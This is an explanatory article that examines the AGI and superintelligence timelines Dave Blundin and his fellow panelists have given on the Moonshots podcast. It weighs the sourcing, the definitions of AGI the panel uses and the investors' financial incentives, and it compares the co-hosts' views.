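# Dave Blundin's AGI and superintelligence timelines on the Moonshots podcast

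## Who Dave Blundin is and how Moonshots discusses AGI

Dave Blundin is a venture investor in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and a regular panelist on Moonshots, a technology podcast hosted by the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis. The panelists often discuss two milestones. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a human can, and superintelligence is AI far beyond the best humans in nearly every field. Blundin has given timelines for both on air, meaning estimates of when they will arrive.

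Blundin has an engineering background. According to his biography at Link Ventures, the firm he founded, he earned a computer science degree at MIT and did research in its AI laboratory on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI systems. He did that research in the 1980s, according to an interview on the podcast The Next Big Idea. In 1992, at a company called Scan-Optics, he worked on quantization, a now-standard technique that stores a network's internal numbers at lower precision to reduce computation and power use. The Link Ventures biography calls him the "godfather" of quantization, but this is his own firm's description. He says he spent six years as an AI researcher.

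Most of his career since then has been in business. The Org's *David Blundin* lists a data-mining company, Cirrus Recognition Systems, and then DataSage, which the software company Vignette bought in January 2000 in a half-billion-dollar deal. He ran Vestmark, a firm whose systems manage investment accounts, from 2001 to 2008. Link Ventures credits him with co-founding 23 companies, at least five of which reached valuations above $100 million. He also teaches a course at MIT on starting AI companies. His technical background is real, but his research dates from decades ago, when networks were tiny by present standards. He sees current AI mainly as an investor and teacher, which puts him in a better position to notice how fast start-ups adopt new models than to judge what the next model will be able to do.

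### The news episodes

Moonshots mixes interviews with news episodes, which were long labeled "WTF Just Happened in Tech". In a news episode, the panel discusses recent headlines, and AGI usually comes up because somebody prominent has just predicted or announced it. Many of the panel's AGI dates are therefore quick reactions to a headline rather than worked-out forecasts. The news episodes have also become longer. Those in the Moonshots listings from November and December 2024 ran 40 to 82 minutes, while the show notes for August and September 2026 list about two a week, most of them well over two hours long.

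Four people make up the regular panel:

- Peter Diamandis, the host, trained as a physician and founded the XPRIZE Foundation, which runs large prize competitions for inventions.
- Salim Ismail was the founding executive director of Singularity University, which Diamandis also founded, and now runs OpenExO, which advises companies on adapting to fast-moving technology.
- Alexander Wissner-Gross is a computer scientist with a Harvard doctorate in physics and the founder of Reified, a company working on AI and complex systems.
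- Blundin is the fourth.

Emad Mostaque, who founded the image-generation company Stability AI and now runs Intelligent Internet, appears so often that he is almost a fifth host.

Blundin probably joined the Moonshots news panel between late December 2024 and early April 2025. News episodes #84 and #94, from early 2024, feature only Diamandis and Ismail, as do #128, #137 and #138, from the last two months of that year. Episode #137 included a segment on what 2025 would bring for AGI. The earliest news episode that can be tied to Blundin is #162, which *Moonshots EP 162* (2025), a third-party summary dated April 4, 2025, describes as a conversation between him, Diamandis and Ismail. He appeared again in #170, Moonshots' *The Trillion Dollar AI Reset* (2025), recorded on May 6. He may have made a one-off appearance earlier, but a Moonshots prediction from 2024 should be credited to him only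 if he is confirmed to be in the episode.

In later episodes, too, a date attributed to "the Moonshots panel" is not necessarily Blundin's. Show notes from autumn 2025 list all four panelists by September 18, but attendance varied. Ismail missed the October 25 recording, and Blundin missed the one on December 2.

### The words the panel uses

Five terms carry most of the discussion, and none of them is difficult.

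AGI means AI that can handle a wide range of tasks. Under most definitions, a single system would qualify if it could draft a contract, find the fault in a program and learn an unfamiliar office job the way a new employee does. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not AGI, because it can only play chess.

Superintelligence, or ASI, refers to how capable an AI is as well as how broad its abilities are. An example would be a system that outperforms the best human experts in nearly every field, including biology and engineering. Some speakers reserve the word for AI that exceeds all humans combined, which could put the date years later.

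Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which is then better at that research. For example, a model might find a cheaper way to train models, and its developers might use it to train a successor that finds an even cheaper one. Much of the disagreement between people with short and long timelines is about whether this loop would speed up or stall.

Scaling means making models more capable by using more computing power and data, for instance by training a model of the same design on ten times as many chips and ten times as much text.

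A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing models. One that comes up later is Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions across many disciplines. People are often tempted to treat a benchmark score as a rough measure of broad ability, but it is a precise measure of performance on a narrow set of tasks.

Of the five, AGI causes the most trouble, because an AGI date means little unless the speaker defines AGI. The podcast's episode list shows this. On June 1, 2026, Moonshots released an episode on Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis's prediction of AGI in 2029. Two days later, it released an interview with the futurist Ray Kurzweil titled "Why AGI Is Close but Not Here Yet". The show notes for #285, recorded on September 1, mention a "four-month AGI timeline" from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Episode #287, recorded a week later, was about a declaration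 by Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, that AGI had arrived.

These people could all see roughly the same public models. Some of the gap between "already here" and "2029" may come from real disagreement about what those models can do, or from private knowledge of unreleased ones. But three years is a lot to explain that way, and a difference in definition explains it easily. Someone with one fixed view of how AI will progress could give three different dates for AGI, depending on the definition. If AGI means passing written exams at expert level in most subjects, they might say it arrived last year. If it means holding down any desk job for a year without supervision, they might say two years from now, and if it has to include running a factory floor, ten.

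A speaker may change their predicted date for AGI because of new evidence or only because they now define AGI differently. They may also keep the same date while adopting a less demanding definition. The Moonshots panelists disagree about what counts as AGI, so two of them may give the same date but be predicting different things.

### The fund and the sponsor

Blundin makes his living from AI companies, and the other three Moonshots panelists earn part of theirs the same way. His firm, Link Ventures, backs early-stage AI start-ups, most of them with founders from MIT or Harvard. One of its funds, Link-XPV, is a joint venture with the podcast's host, Peter Diamandis. KKCG, an investment group that put money into Link-XPV, describes it as a fund for AI start-ups at the seed and incubation stages, and lists Diamandis alongside Blundin, the founder of the parent firm. Link Ventures' *Peter H.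 Diamandis, MD* gives the host the title "Founder and Partner". Wissner-Gross is also on the firm's team page. Ismail has his own fund, and since late May 2026 the show notes have called him a general partner at Exponential Venture Capital/The Organizational Singularity Fund.

The podcast and Link Ventures also advertise each other. From September 2025 to early September 2026, the notes for most news episodes invited listeners to "apply to Dave's and my new fund". Link Ventures lists the podcast's views, more than ten million, in the fund overview on its home page.

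Blundin has a stake, through his firm Link Ventures, in Blitzy, an AI coding company that advertises in nearly every episode. NFX's *Why We Were First Money Into Blitzy*, by a fellow investor, describes a system that reads a large company's existing code, uses thousands of AI agents to write and test changes, and completes 80% or more of a project that would otherwise take months, leaving the rest to humans. Blitzy (2024) announced its first $4.4 million that September, listing Link Ventures first among the investors. Boaz Fachler, a Link principal, had led the deal. Sacra's *Blitzy*, a profile by a private-company research firm, reports that Link invested again in May 2026, when Blitzy raised $200 million at a valuation of $1.4 billion. Both accounts name the firm as the investor and neither mentions a personal holding by Blundin, but as managing partner he would ordinarily share in the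 firm's profits.

Blitzy's chief executive, Brian Elliott, has been a guest on the news episodes at least twice. Blundin was on the panel in September 2025, when the episode notes linked to a Blitzy paper about topping SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that tests whether models can repair real software faults. The May 2026 episode covered AGI definitions, among other subjects. In a testimonial on Link's website, Elliott thanks Blundin for opening doors through "introductions, podcasting, and referrals", which shows that the podcast has commercial value to the portfolio companies. Other AI companies also have ties to Blundin or Link. The Org's *David Blundin* lists him as an investor in and adviser to the model developer Liquid AI since October 2023, and #162 gave a long segment to Mercor, an AI recruiting company that Link had also backed.

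This matters because a venture fund depends on the belief that AI companies will soon be worth far more than they are now. That belief leads investors to put in money and founders to leave university to start companies. A panelist in Blundin's position gains when listeners expect fast progress, and he loses little if a predicted date slips. This incentive probably affects which headlines get twenty minutes of discussion, which benchmark appears on the slide, and whether the panel includes someone whose job is to be skeptical. The summary of #162 called the panel "uniformly bullish" and found no skeptical counterpoint.

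Blundin could be right about AGI despite his investments in AI companies. Someone who sincerely concluded in 2023 that AGI was near would also have bought into such companies, so his belief could as easily have led to the investments as resulted from them. His financial interest also doesn't clearly favor early dates. If a general model from one of the big laboratories could do any programming job, customers would have less reason to pay Blitzy, and in April 2026 the panel discussed the threat that the laboratories posed to specialized software companies. An investor like Blundin wants rapid progress that leaves room for start-ups, which is not quite the same as AGI next year. It is sensible to discount his unsupported claims but not his arguments, since anyone can check evidence such as a benchmark score he cites.

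### How the record was made

Blundin has made nearly all his statements about AGI on Moonshots in conversation, and the written versions are software-generated transcripts of varying quality. One automatic transcript labels its four speakers A, B, C and D, and misspells the name of Ben Lamm, the head of the de-extinction company Colossal, as "Ben Lamb". A careful reader can still work out who is speaking. Speaker A welcomes the audience and remarks that Dave is in Boston today, and Speaker C answers that he is back in Boston, so A is Diamandis and C is Blundin. These labels apply only to that transcript, because the software assigns new letters for each file. Even within one file, the software can mislabel lines when the four speakers interrupt each other, and one wrong letter is enough to attribute to Blundin a date that Wissner-Gross proposed.

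Episode summaries are shorter and read more smoothly, but they carry a different risk because they paraphrase. The summary of #162 misspells Mercor as "Merkor" throughout and attributes opinions to Dave or Salim without quoting them or giving a time more exact than a block of eight to twelve minutes. Those attributions may well be right, but a summarizer can easily assign a remark to the wrong panelist or turn a question into a claim, and readers could not tell from the summary.

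The show notes are the most dependable source for who was present, who advertised and when an episode was recorded. Episodes do not always come out in order. The notes to #282 say it was recorded on August 20, 2026, but the listing shows it was released on August 29, a minute after #284, which had been recorded only the day before. A prediction is best dated by when it was recorded, since a new model can come out before the episode does. "AGI" in an episode title usually refers to someone else's claim that the panel discussed, so it is not evidence of Blundin's own view. A predicted date can safely be attributed to him when he states it in the recording, or in a transcript where the surrounding conversation identifies him as the speaker.

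## What Blundin has said about dates

Dave Blundin names no year for AGI or superintelligence in the episodes where a transcript identifies his lines. His clearest dated prediction is that AI would be able to mislead large parts of the public in 2026, which does not require AGI. He also endorses other people's AGI forecasts, especially Elon Musk's, and urges founders to hurry. In a clip or summary, either can be mistaken for a forecast of his own. Most AGI dates that appear to be Blundin's come from a guest, a headline or an unidentified speaker.

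### 2025: GPT-5, chips and other people's dates

The panel recorded episode #173 on May 20, 2025, with Anish Acharya, a consumer software investor at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. The transcript from Moonshots (2025) begins with a montage of lines from the episode. In one, a speaker dates "the end of white collar work" to between 2029 and 2031. The transcript has no speaker labels, so any of the four people on the recording could have said it.

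The montage for #202, from October 2025, includes the line that AGI "could be achieved by 2026". This may not be a panelist's own opinion, because Diamandis later introduces the same words as a quotation from the AI researcher Aleksander Madry (Moonshots, 2025). Blundin was in Boston that day and did not take part, so nothing in #202 counts toward his record.

Blundin's lines are easier to pick out later in #173, when the conversation turned to GPT-5, OpenAI's next major model, which was then in safety testing. Diamandis associated it with software that rewrites itself and sets off an intelligence explosion. Acharya expected a modest step beyond OpenAI's existing reasoning models. Blundin was more excited, saying, "I think it's going to blow our minds." He reasoned that every earlier jump had done so and that OpenAI would not release the model otherwise. He thought GPT-5 would diagnose a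 rash perfectly from a picture and turn a still image into a 3D scene. The speaker is identifiable as Blundin because he mentions having interviewed Sam Altman at MIT, as Blundin also does in a later episode, and because Acharya calls him Dave when answering the point about still images. He sounded sure that GPT-5 would impress people, but he did not connect it to AGI or to a date.

After Diamandis handed him a slide about India's plans to make its own processors, Blundin predicted that AI chips would be "unbelievably constrained" for at least three or four years (until 2028 or 2029), and maybe forever. He estimated that the industry would make 20 million new AI processors in 2025, which he thought was nowhere near enough even for basic call-center work.

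A speaker in #173 also predicted that software developers would soon direct AI agents instead of writing code with an AI's help. Blundin is a likely candidate, but the exchange doesn't make clear who was speaking. The speaker noted that scores on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs, had risen from perhaps 10% to 60% within a year or two. He was certain that the change was coming but not when, and said it could take three months, a year or two years.

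Two weeks later, on June 5, Diamandis and Blundin interviewed Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, for Moonshots #183, *Ex-Google CEO* (2025), which came out on July 22. The episode notes include forecasts of superintelligence, defined as intelligence beyond the sum of what humans can do, by 2035 and of AI "savants" in every field within five years. The notes leave open whether those savants would ever merge into something superhuman, and they don't attribute either forecast to a speaker. Because the episode is built around Schmidt, the dates are most likely his, and there is no basis for crediting them to Blundin.

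Schmidt returned in November for #206, a conversation with Diamandis and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. In the opening montage from Moonshots (2025), a guest suggests that real superintelligence probably needs another algorithmic breakthrough. Two months later, Diamandis recalled that Schmidt and Li had put AGI five or six years away. Moments earlier, he had listed Schmidt among those who expected it at about the same time as Musk, in 2026. Schmidt may have used different definitions on different occasions, or Diamandis may have misremembered one of his forecasts. Blundin recorded his own conversation with Schmidt that week, about competition between the United States and China and the catastrophes that AI might cause.

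The shortest timeline linked to Blundin in 2025 comes from advice in a summary of #192 to assume that AGI and superintelligence are two to three years away and to plan careers accordingly. The summary doesn't identify the speaker, and advice is different from a forecast. Someone who thinks AGI has a one-in-three chance of arriving by 2028, but will more likely arrive later, might still sincerely and sensibly tell a student to plan for the earlier date because being caught unprepared would be so harmful.

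### Musk's forecast of AGI in 2026

On January 6, 2026, Moonshots released episode #220, a three-hour interview with Musk that Diamandis and Blundin recorded at Tesla's factory in Texas. According to the summary of Moonshots' *Elon Musk on AGI Timeline, US vs China, Job Markets, Clean Energy* (2026), Musk forecast AGI by 2026 and massive disruption to white-collar work within three to seven years. A listener's blog post, *Elon Musk (Moonshots)* (2026), adds that he expected AI to surpass the combined intelligence of all humans by 2030.

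Blundin mostly asked questions, and one of his few assessments of current AI was cautious. When Musk was talking about chip design, Blundin said he had tried designing a circuit with AI a couple of weeks earlier and that it was "not happening yet." Musk answered that it would happen very soon, and Blundin said "Yeah". The Singju Post's transcript (2026), which names the speakers, confirms that the remark about the circuit is Blundin's.

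Later in the interview Blundin asked how much energy people would need, apart from computing, "in an abundant world, five years from now". Abundance by 2031 was the premise of his question, though out of context it could look like a forecast. He may have borrowed the premise from Musk and Diamandis, who had been talking about abundance for half an hour. When he also said that the sense of urgency was "off the charts", he was describing entrepreneurs who drop out of university, not the approach of AGI.

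Three days later, in #221 (Moonshots, *The 2026 Timeline*, 2026), Blundin called the interview a validation of "the urgency of the year". He said that Musk "would know better than anyone on the planet" and that Musk thought everyone was greatly underestimating the impact of 2026. Diamandis then restated the forecast that AGI would arrive that year and asked the panel what AGI even meant. Blundin did not repeat or dispute the date. He said that people who use AI agents every day know exactly what the agents can and cannot do, and that debating the definition feels like missing the boat.

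Many engineers would sympathize with that answer. But because Blundin declines to define AGI, his timeline for it can't be tested.

Blundin was much more definite about manipulation. When Diamandis asked him about Altman's advertisement for a head of preparedness at OpenAI, Blundin replied that models could already manipulate people, and that this was "happening this year" whether or not the models were sentient. He said that the models, or someone using them, would be able to persuade a huge part of society of something false at any time. He added that no law prevented AI from flooding voters with fake information just before an election, and again he said "this year". By that he meant 2026, and the prediction does not depend on when AGI arrives.

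Another remark in #221 sounds like an AGI forecast but is less specific. Blundin said that Musk, Altman and the former Google executive Mo Gawdat had all told him they wished "it" were not happening so fast, and concluded that it was coming "way sooner than we have any plans whatsoever". The panel had been discussing whether AI could be trained to tell the truth and whether people would misuse it, so "it" could mean AGI or persuasive AI in the hands of bad actors. Either way, he meant that it would arrive before society had prepared for it, which could be true even if it arrived in 2035.

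He also said that technology grows exponentially over the long run, but that a shorter cycle within that growth makes some years boring, such as 2001 and 2002, after the first internet boom. In January 2026, the year felt unusual to him because he thought both the cycle and the long-run trend were rising. On this view, a year or two of flat progress would not refute him, because the long-run trend could stay the same.

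### How good Musk's dates have been

Blundin's endorsement depends on how reliable Musk's forecasts are, and in #221 he said, "I haven't seen Elon be wrong yet." He was responding to a post in which Musk predicted double-digit economic growth within 12 to 18 months and triple-digit growth within five years. Blundin admitted that he knew nobody else who would publicly predict this and that the timescale was hard to fathom. He treated Musk's record as a reason to take the prediction seriously, which is weaker than saying he believed it.

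Diamandis corrected him almost at once, saying that Musk is right about the direction but off on his timelines, and gave self-driving cars and Tesla's humanoid robot as examples. Musk's AGI forecasts on the podcast fit that description. He appeared on #91 in March 2024, more than a year before Blundin's earliest confirmed appearance on the panel. According to Ray Data Co's *Elon Musk on AGI Safety, Superintelligence, and Neuralink (2024)* (2024), a set of notes on that episode, Musk gave even odds that AI would be better than any individual human by the end of 2025, and expected it to exceed all humans combined by 2029 or 2030. By January 2026 he expected AGI later that year, so by his own account it had not arrived by the end of 2025. His date for AI surpassing all humans combined had barely moved. The 2025 miss was not a blunder, since even-odds forecasts should fail half the time.

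Musk also told Blundin in #220 that Grok 5, the next major version of his company's model, would come out in the first quarter of 2026. According to Ray Data Co (2026), in late April the panel discussed a roadmap that still placed Grok 4.4 and 4.5 before Grok 5. The roadmap labeled Grok 5 as AGI and Grok 6 as superintelligence. Wissner-Gross reasonably dismissed it as a meme rather than a timeline, since a company can label a version AGI without any new evidence. Six months before that discussion, in #202, Emad Mostaque had relayed Musk's estimate that Grok 5 had a 10% chance of being AGI.

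The growth forecast that impressed Blundin seems to have softened too. In a later conversation with Diamandis in 2026, also released by Moonshots, Musk said "we're in the hard takeoff", meaning a very sudden jump in AI capability. But he predicted that the economy would be at least ten times its current size in ten years, which requires growth of about 26% a year. Under the earlier forecast of triple-digit growth, the economy would at least double every year, making it at least 32 times larger after five years. Musk did say "greater than", so the two forecasts can both be true, but the later one requires much less growth. Only Musk and Diamandis speak in the transcript, so it doesn't include Blundin's reaction.

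### After January 2026

Ray Kurzweil was the guest on #223 later in January. Notes from Ray Data Co (2026) include the claim that his 2029 date for AGI now seems "overly conservative" and that some people predict 2027. Blundin, Diamandis, Ismail and Wissner-Gross were all on the episode, and the notes do not attribute the claim to any of them. The people who predict 2027 may not have been on the episode.

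The notes do attribute to Blundin a remark from the April episode with the Grok roadmap. He said that people in the "post-AGI" world would become senior by starting companies rather than working their way up. The panel had just discussed a report that a third of employees expected Mythos, an Anthropic model, to replace entry-level engineers within three months. Blundin was evidently treating AGI as something that would arrive during the careers of people now starting out. That could mean 2027 or 2040, when a 22-year-old hired in 2026 would be only 36.

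Searches for Blundin's name will miss some of his appearances. The machine-made summary of *The AI CEO Arrives*, an early 2026 Moonshots episode, lists the co-host at MIT as "Dave Asprey", the name of a well-known wellness author.

Late summer gave Blundin one occasion after another to state a timeline. The episode notes collected under Moonshots' *Frontier Labs Want to Slow Down, OpenAI Delays Its 2026 IPO* (2026) name him on each of these recordings:

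- #282, on August 20, covered OpenAI's pause in training its most advanced models.
- #283 asked whether the singularity, the point at which AI-driven change becomes too fast to follow, was slowing down, and discussed Altman's changing views.
- #285, on September 1, covered Altman's four-month AGI timeline.
- #286, on September 4, discussed how GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new model, performed on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3.
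- #287, on September 8, took up Jensen Huang's declaration that AGI had arrived.
- #288 and #291, on September 10 and 16, dealt with calls to slow AI development.

The notes list the subjects but not who argued what. Even a short reply from Blundin to Huang would depend on the definition of AGI. Fortune (2026) reported that in March Huang defined it as the ability to create a billion-dollar company. There is also no confirmed AGI date from Blundin for June's episodes on Demis Hassabis and Kurzweil, or for October to December 2026.

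### Whether his timeline moved

The record is too thin to show whether Blundin's AGI timeline has changed. That would take two confirmed dates for the same milestone, one from before a major model release and one from after it, and the record does not yet contain even one. It also has no starting point from the years when other forecasts were changing fastest. Ray Data Co's *AI Deep Fakes, AGI, Sam Altman & the Latest in Tech* (2024) summarizes a February 2024 episode from before Blundin joined the panel. That episode featured a chart from the investment firm ARK Invest, in which the expected wait for AGI fell from 50 years in 2020 to eight in 2023.

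His views on one narrower ability, chip design, can be roughly compared over time. In May 2025, during the discussion of India's chips, a speaker who is almost certainly Blundin said that AI was "getting really good at chip design" and that he had been working on it a couple of weekends before. He imagined a pipeline in which each new algorithm would immediately lead to a new chip design. In January 2026, after the releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, he reported that circuit design with AI was not happening yet. If anything, he had become more cautious, though he may have tried a harder task the second time. A tool can also be getting really good at something without yet being able to do it unaided.

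His experience with AI agents changed in the other direction. In #221 he said he worked with them seven or eight hours a day, had 50 running, and found his working life unrecognizable from two years before. If he was the speaker in May 2025 who expected people to start directing agents within three months to two years, then at least for him the change came well within that range. He did not draw a new AGI date from this experience.

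Blundin's tone became more urgent. In May 2025 he was looking forward to the next model's features, in January 2026 he was warning that society had no plans, and by April he was talking about careers after AGI. Either a shrinking timeline or a fixed date that was getting closer could explain the change. Someone who believed throughout that AGI would come at the end of 2027 would have sounded more urgent as the wait fell from 31 months in May 2025 to 20 months in April 2026. Blundin had also just spent three hours with Musk, and said he came out of the meeting believing that a few great people set the pace of history.

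## How his co-hosts' views differ

None of Dave Blundin's three co-hosts on Moonshots expects AGI to arrive in a particular year. Alexander Wissner-Gross thinks general intelligence arrived long ago and would rather use test scores than argue about the word. Salim Ismail objects that AGI has no agreed definition or test. Peter Diamandis has already declared that AGI is here, though he also expects its arrival to have no clear moment. Blundin mostly sides with Wissner-Gross.

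### The exchange in January 2026

The four discussed the question for about eight minutes in episode #221. The Moonshots transcript identifies them only by letter, but the names they call each other show that A is mostly Diamandis, C is Wissner-Gross, D is Ismail and E is Blundin. A separate summary from Moonshots (2026) matches these attributions for two of the remarks. The letters are least reliable where Diamandis plays a video, because the software labels the voice in the clip as several different speakers.

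Diamandis began by asking what AGI was and how anyone would know it had arrived, then played two clips. In one, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said that by some definitions AGI had already arrived, since Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote code about as well as many of the company's developers. But she said Claude still couldn't do many things people can, and she thought the concept might be outdated. In the other, Mo Gawdat laughed at people who invent a definition and then argue over whether AI has met it. He took the general meaning to be AI that beats humans at every task.

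Ismail answered first, recalling that people had started talking about AGI to contrast it with narrow systems such as anti-lock brakes and credit card fraud detection. He divided intelligence into five branches: finding patterns in data, the collective intelligence of groups, evolution, movement in the physical world, and awareness. His example for movement was the sea squirt, which moves around as a larva, then settles on a rock and eats its own brain because it no longer needs to move. He also liked LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman's idea that, although no human is the world's best artist, marine biologist and accountant, one AI could be all three and make connections between the fields. Ismail concluded that AGI would complement human intelligence and that equating the two was a mistake.

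Diamandis then said that Wissner-Gross had argued AGI arrived long ago. Wissner-Gross replied that he had argued *general intelligence* arrived long ago, and he called whether "AGI" had arrived a trick question. He credited the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* with popularizing the term for a machine that can perform any intellectual task a human can. Since then, he said, everyone had made up their own definition. He joked that Skynet, the hostile AI in the Terminator films, would only need to send robots back in time to start arguments about AGI, because AI would keep improving while everybody was distracted.

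His history is slightly off, because Bostrom's wording was not the original definition. *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, but a Google DeepMind podcast with Shane Legg, a co-founder of the company, traces the term to a 1997 conference paper on nanotechnology and security, and credits Legg with popularizing it later.

Blundin said he completely agreed with Wissner-Gross, and admitted he felt an urge to check on his AI agents during the recording. When Diamandis asked whether the term mattered, Blundin answered that heavy users can see what the agents do while other people debate definitions. Diamandis wanted better metrics and suggested inventing some. Ismail thought most of these things are easier to label afterward. Wissner-Gross ended the discussion by saying that benchmarks let people be rigorous about what they are discussing.

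Blundin and Wissner-Gross both dismissed the debate, but they rely on different evidence. Wissner-Gross relies on benchmark scores, which anyone can look up and ask how the testers got them. Blundin draws on his own daily work, which listeners can't check. But someone who uses agents for hours on real work will run into failures that a fixed set of test questions never reveals.

### Wissner-Gross on general intelligence

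Wissner-Gross's view makes most sense if "general" describes breadth rather than skill. A person who is mediocre at everything is still generally intelligent, and a program that can translate a letter, summarize a report and write simple code is likewise general even if it does all three badly. If such programs have existed for years, there is no AGI arrival date left to predict, and the useful question is how good the models have become at particular tasks, which benchmarks can measure.

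The only date given for this view is secondhand. In October 2025, in #202, Diamandis told the audience that Wissner-Gross, who was absent, thought AGI had existed for at least five years, which would mean since 2020 or earlier. Diamandis named no model, but the obvious candidate is GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020 and that could attempt many kinds of task from written instructions. GPT-3 was not AGI by the definition Wissner-Gross credits to Bostrom, because it failed at many intellectual tasks. Wissner-Gross avoids contradicting himself only by separating "general intelligence" from "AGI", a distinction Diamandis left out.

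Wissner-Gross does argue from scores in practice. In #238, recorded at Diamandis's Abundance Summit in March 2026, he said that AI could solve about 38% of a set of research-level mathematics problems. According to Moonshots, he concluded, "Math is cooked." Most of the problems were still unsolved, so he was relying on the trend to continue. That judgment held up, and by September the panel was discussing OpenAI's solution of the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow and had been the subject of one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

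On Diamandis's *AGI Is Here You Just Don't Realize It Yet*, episode #153 from February 2025, which featured Gawdat and Ismail, Gawdat argued that AGI had effectively arrived, partly because of how OpenAI's model o3 had scored on the reasoning test ARC-AGI. By September 2026 the test was in its third version, and Moonshots claimed in the title of episode #286 that GPT-6 Astra had saturated that one too. The scores show real progress, but someone still has to decide which score warrants the term "AGI". Wissner-Gross would presumably reply that nobody needs to use the term. Even so, *SpaceX Goes Public, Claude's Mythos Release, and the US Data Center Delay*, episode #246 from April 2026, includes a remark, probably his, that anyone not "feeling the AGI" isn't paying attention, which appeals to the kind of impressions that benchmarks were supposed to replace.

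### Ismail's objection

Ismail has made much the same complaint since before Blundin joined the show. In #84, in February 2024, he said that nobody could define intelligence or knew what it would mean for AI to overtake ours. According to Ray Data Co, he added that IQ tests measure only two of about twelve facets of intelligence. By October 2025, in #202, he had counted 14 definitions of AGI and still no test. He accepted that AI was improving on what IQ tests measure, which he described as speed of thought and the ability to match concepts between frameworks. The tests leave out emotional and musical intelligence, among others, and he noted that people often use emotional intelligence in business decisions. In January 2026, he added a positive view to the complaint, that AI complements human intelligence.

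His objection is strongest if intelligence is a bundle of separate abilities. AI would then overtake workers in different fields at different times, perhaps programmers in 2026, marine biologists in 2028 and plumbers in 2035. There would be no objective reason to call any one of those years the date of AGI.

In episode #202, the panel discussed two AGI estimates from other people. Aleksander Madry had suggested that people might declare AGI by the end of 2026, and Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had put it ten years away. A speaker, most likely Diamandis, found it interesting that the middle date was 2029, the year Ray Kurzweil had predicted. The midpoint is actually closer to 2031. More importantly, the two estimates seem to describe different events, so a date halfway between them doesn't predict either one. The Moonshots transcript links Madry's date to AI starting to spread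 through the economy, while Emad Mostaque wondered whether Karpathy meant AI that can do everything a human can.

A date for AGI can still be meaningful without an agreed definition if the forecaster supplies a criterion, because others can check the forecast even if they would have chosen a different criterion. As a guest in episode #223, in January 2026, Kurzweil defined AGI as expert-level performance in thousands of fields, plus the ability to combine insights across them, and said he expects it by 2029. At the end of that year, testers could give the best models hard problems from a few hundred fields. There would be arguments about borderline cases, but if the models failed in half the fields, Kurzweil would be wrong. His criterion is very close to the artist, marine biologist and accountant example that Ismail likes, so Ismail already has most of a test.

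In Moonshots' *Financializing Super Intelligence, Amazon's $50B Late Fee* (2026), episode #235, the panel mentioned a definition used between OpenAI and Microsoft that ties AGI to roughly $100 billion in earnings. This criterion is precise, since an accountant could identify the quarter in which it was met, but it is a poor measure of AGI. A company might earn that much from a narrow product with a billion customers, and a truly general AI might earn less if competitors sold something similar cheaply.

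Ismail's objection therefore works against AGI dates given without a criterion for AGI. That includes Blundin's praise for Elon Musk's judgment about 2026, since Blundin didn't say what he himself would count as AGI. The objection is weaker against forecasts of what tasks AI will be able to do. If emotional intelligence improves a business decision, a test can compare the decisions without a definition of emotion. Ismail also conceded in #202 that AI might one day mimic emotional intelligence. Awareness is harder to test, but most definitions of AGI don't require it.

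### Diamandis and the year of the singularity

Diamandis answered Ismail in #202 with "I'm going to declare AGI is here", and said the world was now heading toward superintelligence. Eleven weeks later, in #221, he asked whether AGI had arrived and called 2026 the "year of the singularity". He did not define AGI in either episode.

Later in #221, he offered a better idea than either slogan when he said that AI consciousness would arrive at "a blurred moment in time". He compared it to AGI and to the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by talking to both. People treated the Turing test as the great landmark in AI for decades, yet hardly anyone could name the day models became able to pass it. Wissner-Gross made a similar point in #223, saying that AI had passed the test with a whimper. If AGI arrives the same way, people may eventually agree that it has happened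 but never agree on when. Diamandis also read out a post by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who described a response from Claude Opus 4.5 as an "I sure am talking to an AGI" moment. Different people could have moments like that years apart.

"Year of the singularity" is harder to defend. A few minutes before Diamandis used the phrase, Wissner-Gross had explained that every point on an exponential curve looks like the bend. If a quantity doubles every year, each year adds as much as all the previous years combined. Diamandis himself had just said that every year would be the most important in hundreds of years. Kurzweil, who did the most to popularize the word "singularity", puts it in 2045 and says it requires humans to become a thousand times more intelligent by merging with AI.

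On Moonshots around July 2026, Diamandis welcomed listeners to "the coming singularity", then changed "coming" to "present" and finally to "continuous". A continuous singularity has no specific year, but it fits his idea of a blurred moment.

### Kurzweil, Hassabis and Huang

The panel judges other forecasts against Kurzweil's 2029 date for AGI. In #84, they discussed how experts who once laughed at the date had moved toward it. In #223, Kurzweil said that the argument over whether AGI had arrived would last three or four years and end in 2029. He returned in June 2026 for a Moonshots interview on why AGI had not yet arrived, seven months after Diamandis had declared that it had. Kurzweil's demanding definition of AGI is enough to explain the difference.

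The panel discussed Demis Hassabis's AGI prediction in #260. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reported in late May that he still broadly expected AGI around 2030 and now saw 2029 as a possibility. The episode's title presented 2029, the early end of his range, as his forecast. It is unknown whether any panelist pointed this out on air.

Jensen Huang's two announcements of AGI strongly support Ismail's complaint. Fortune's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (2026) covered the first, in March. In September, Huang wrote that OpenAI's Astra had achieved AGI after training on 100,000 Nvidia chips, according to Roytburg's *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026). If AGI already existed in March, Astra was not the first model to achieve it, unless Huang meant something different the second time.

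Huang also has a commercial interest in AI, because his company sells the chips it runs on. The Next Web (2026) contrasted his post with one by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who called for extreme caution and expected laboratories to start slowing down voluntarily. It also noted that AGI has no agreed definition and no independent test, a point Ismail had been making for years.

How each panelist responded to Huang in #287 is unknown. Judging by their earlier positions, Diamandis had little reason to object, since he had made the same claim eleven months earlier, and Wissner-Gross could have said that Huang's claim came years late.

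### The four panelists compared

| Panelist | Meaning of AGI | Date | What would change his mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dave Blundin | Unknown; he considers debating the definition a distraction | Unknown | Unknown |
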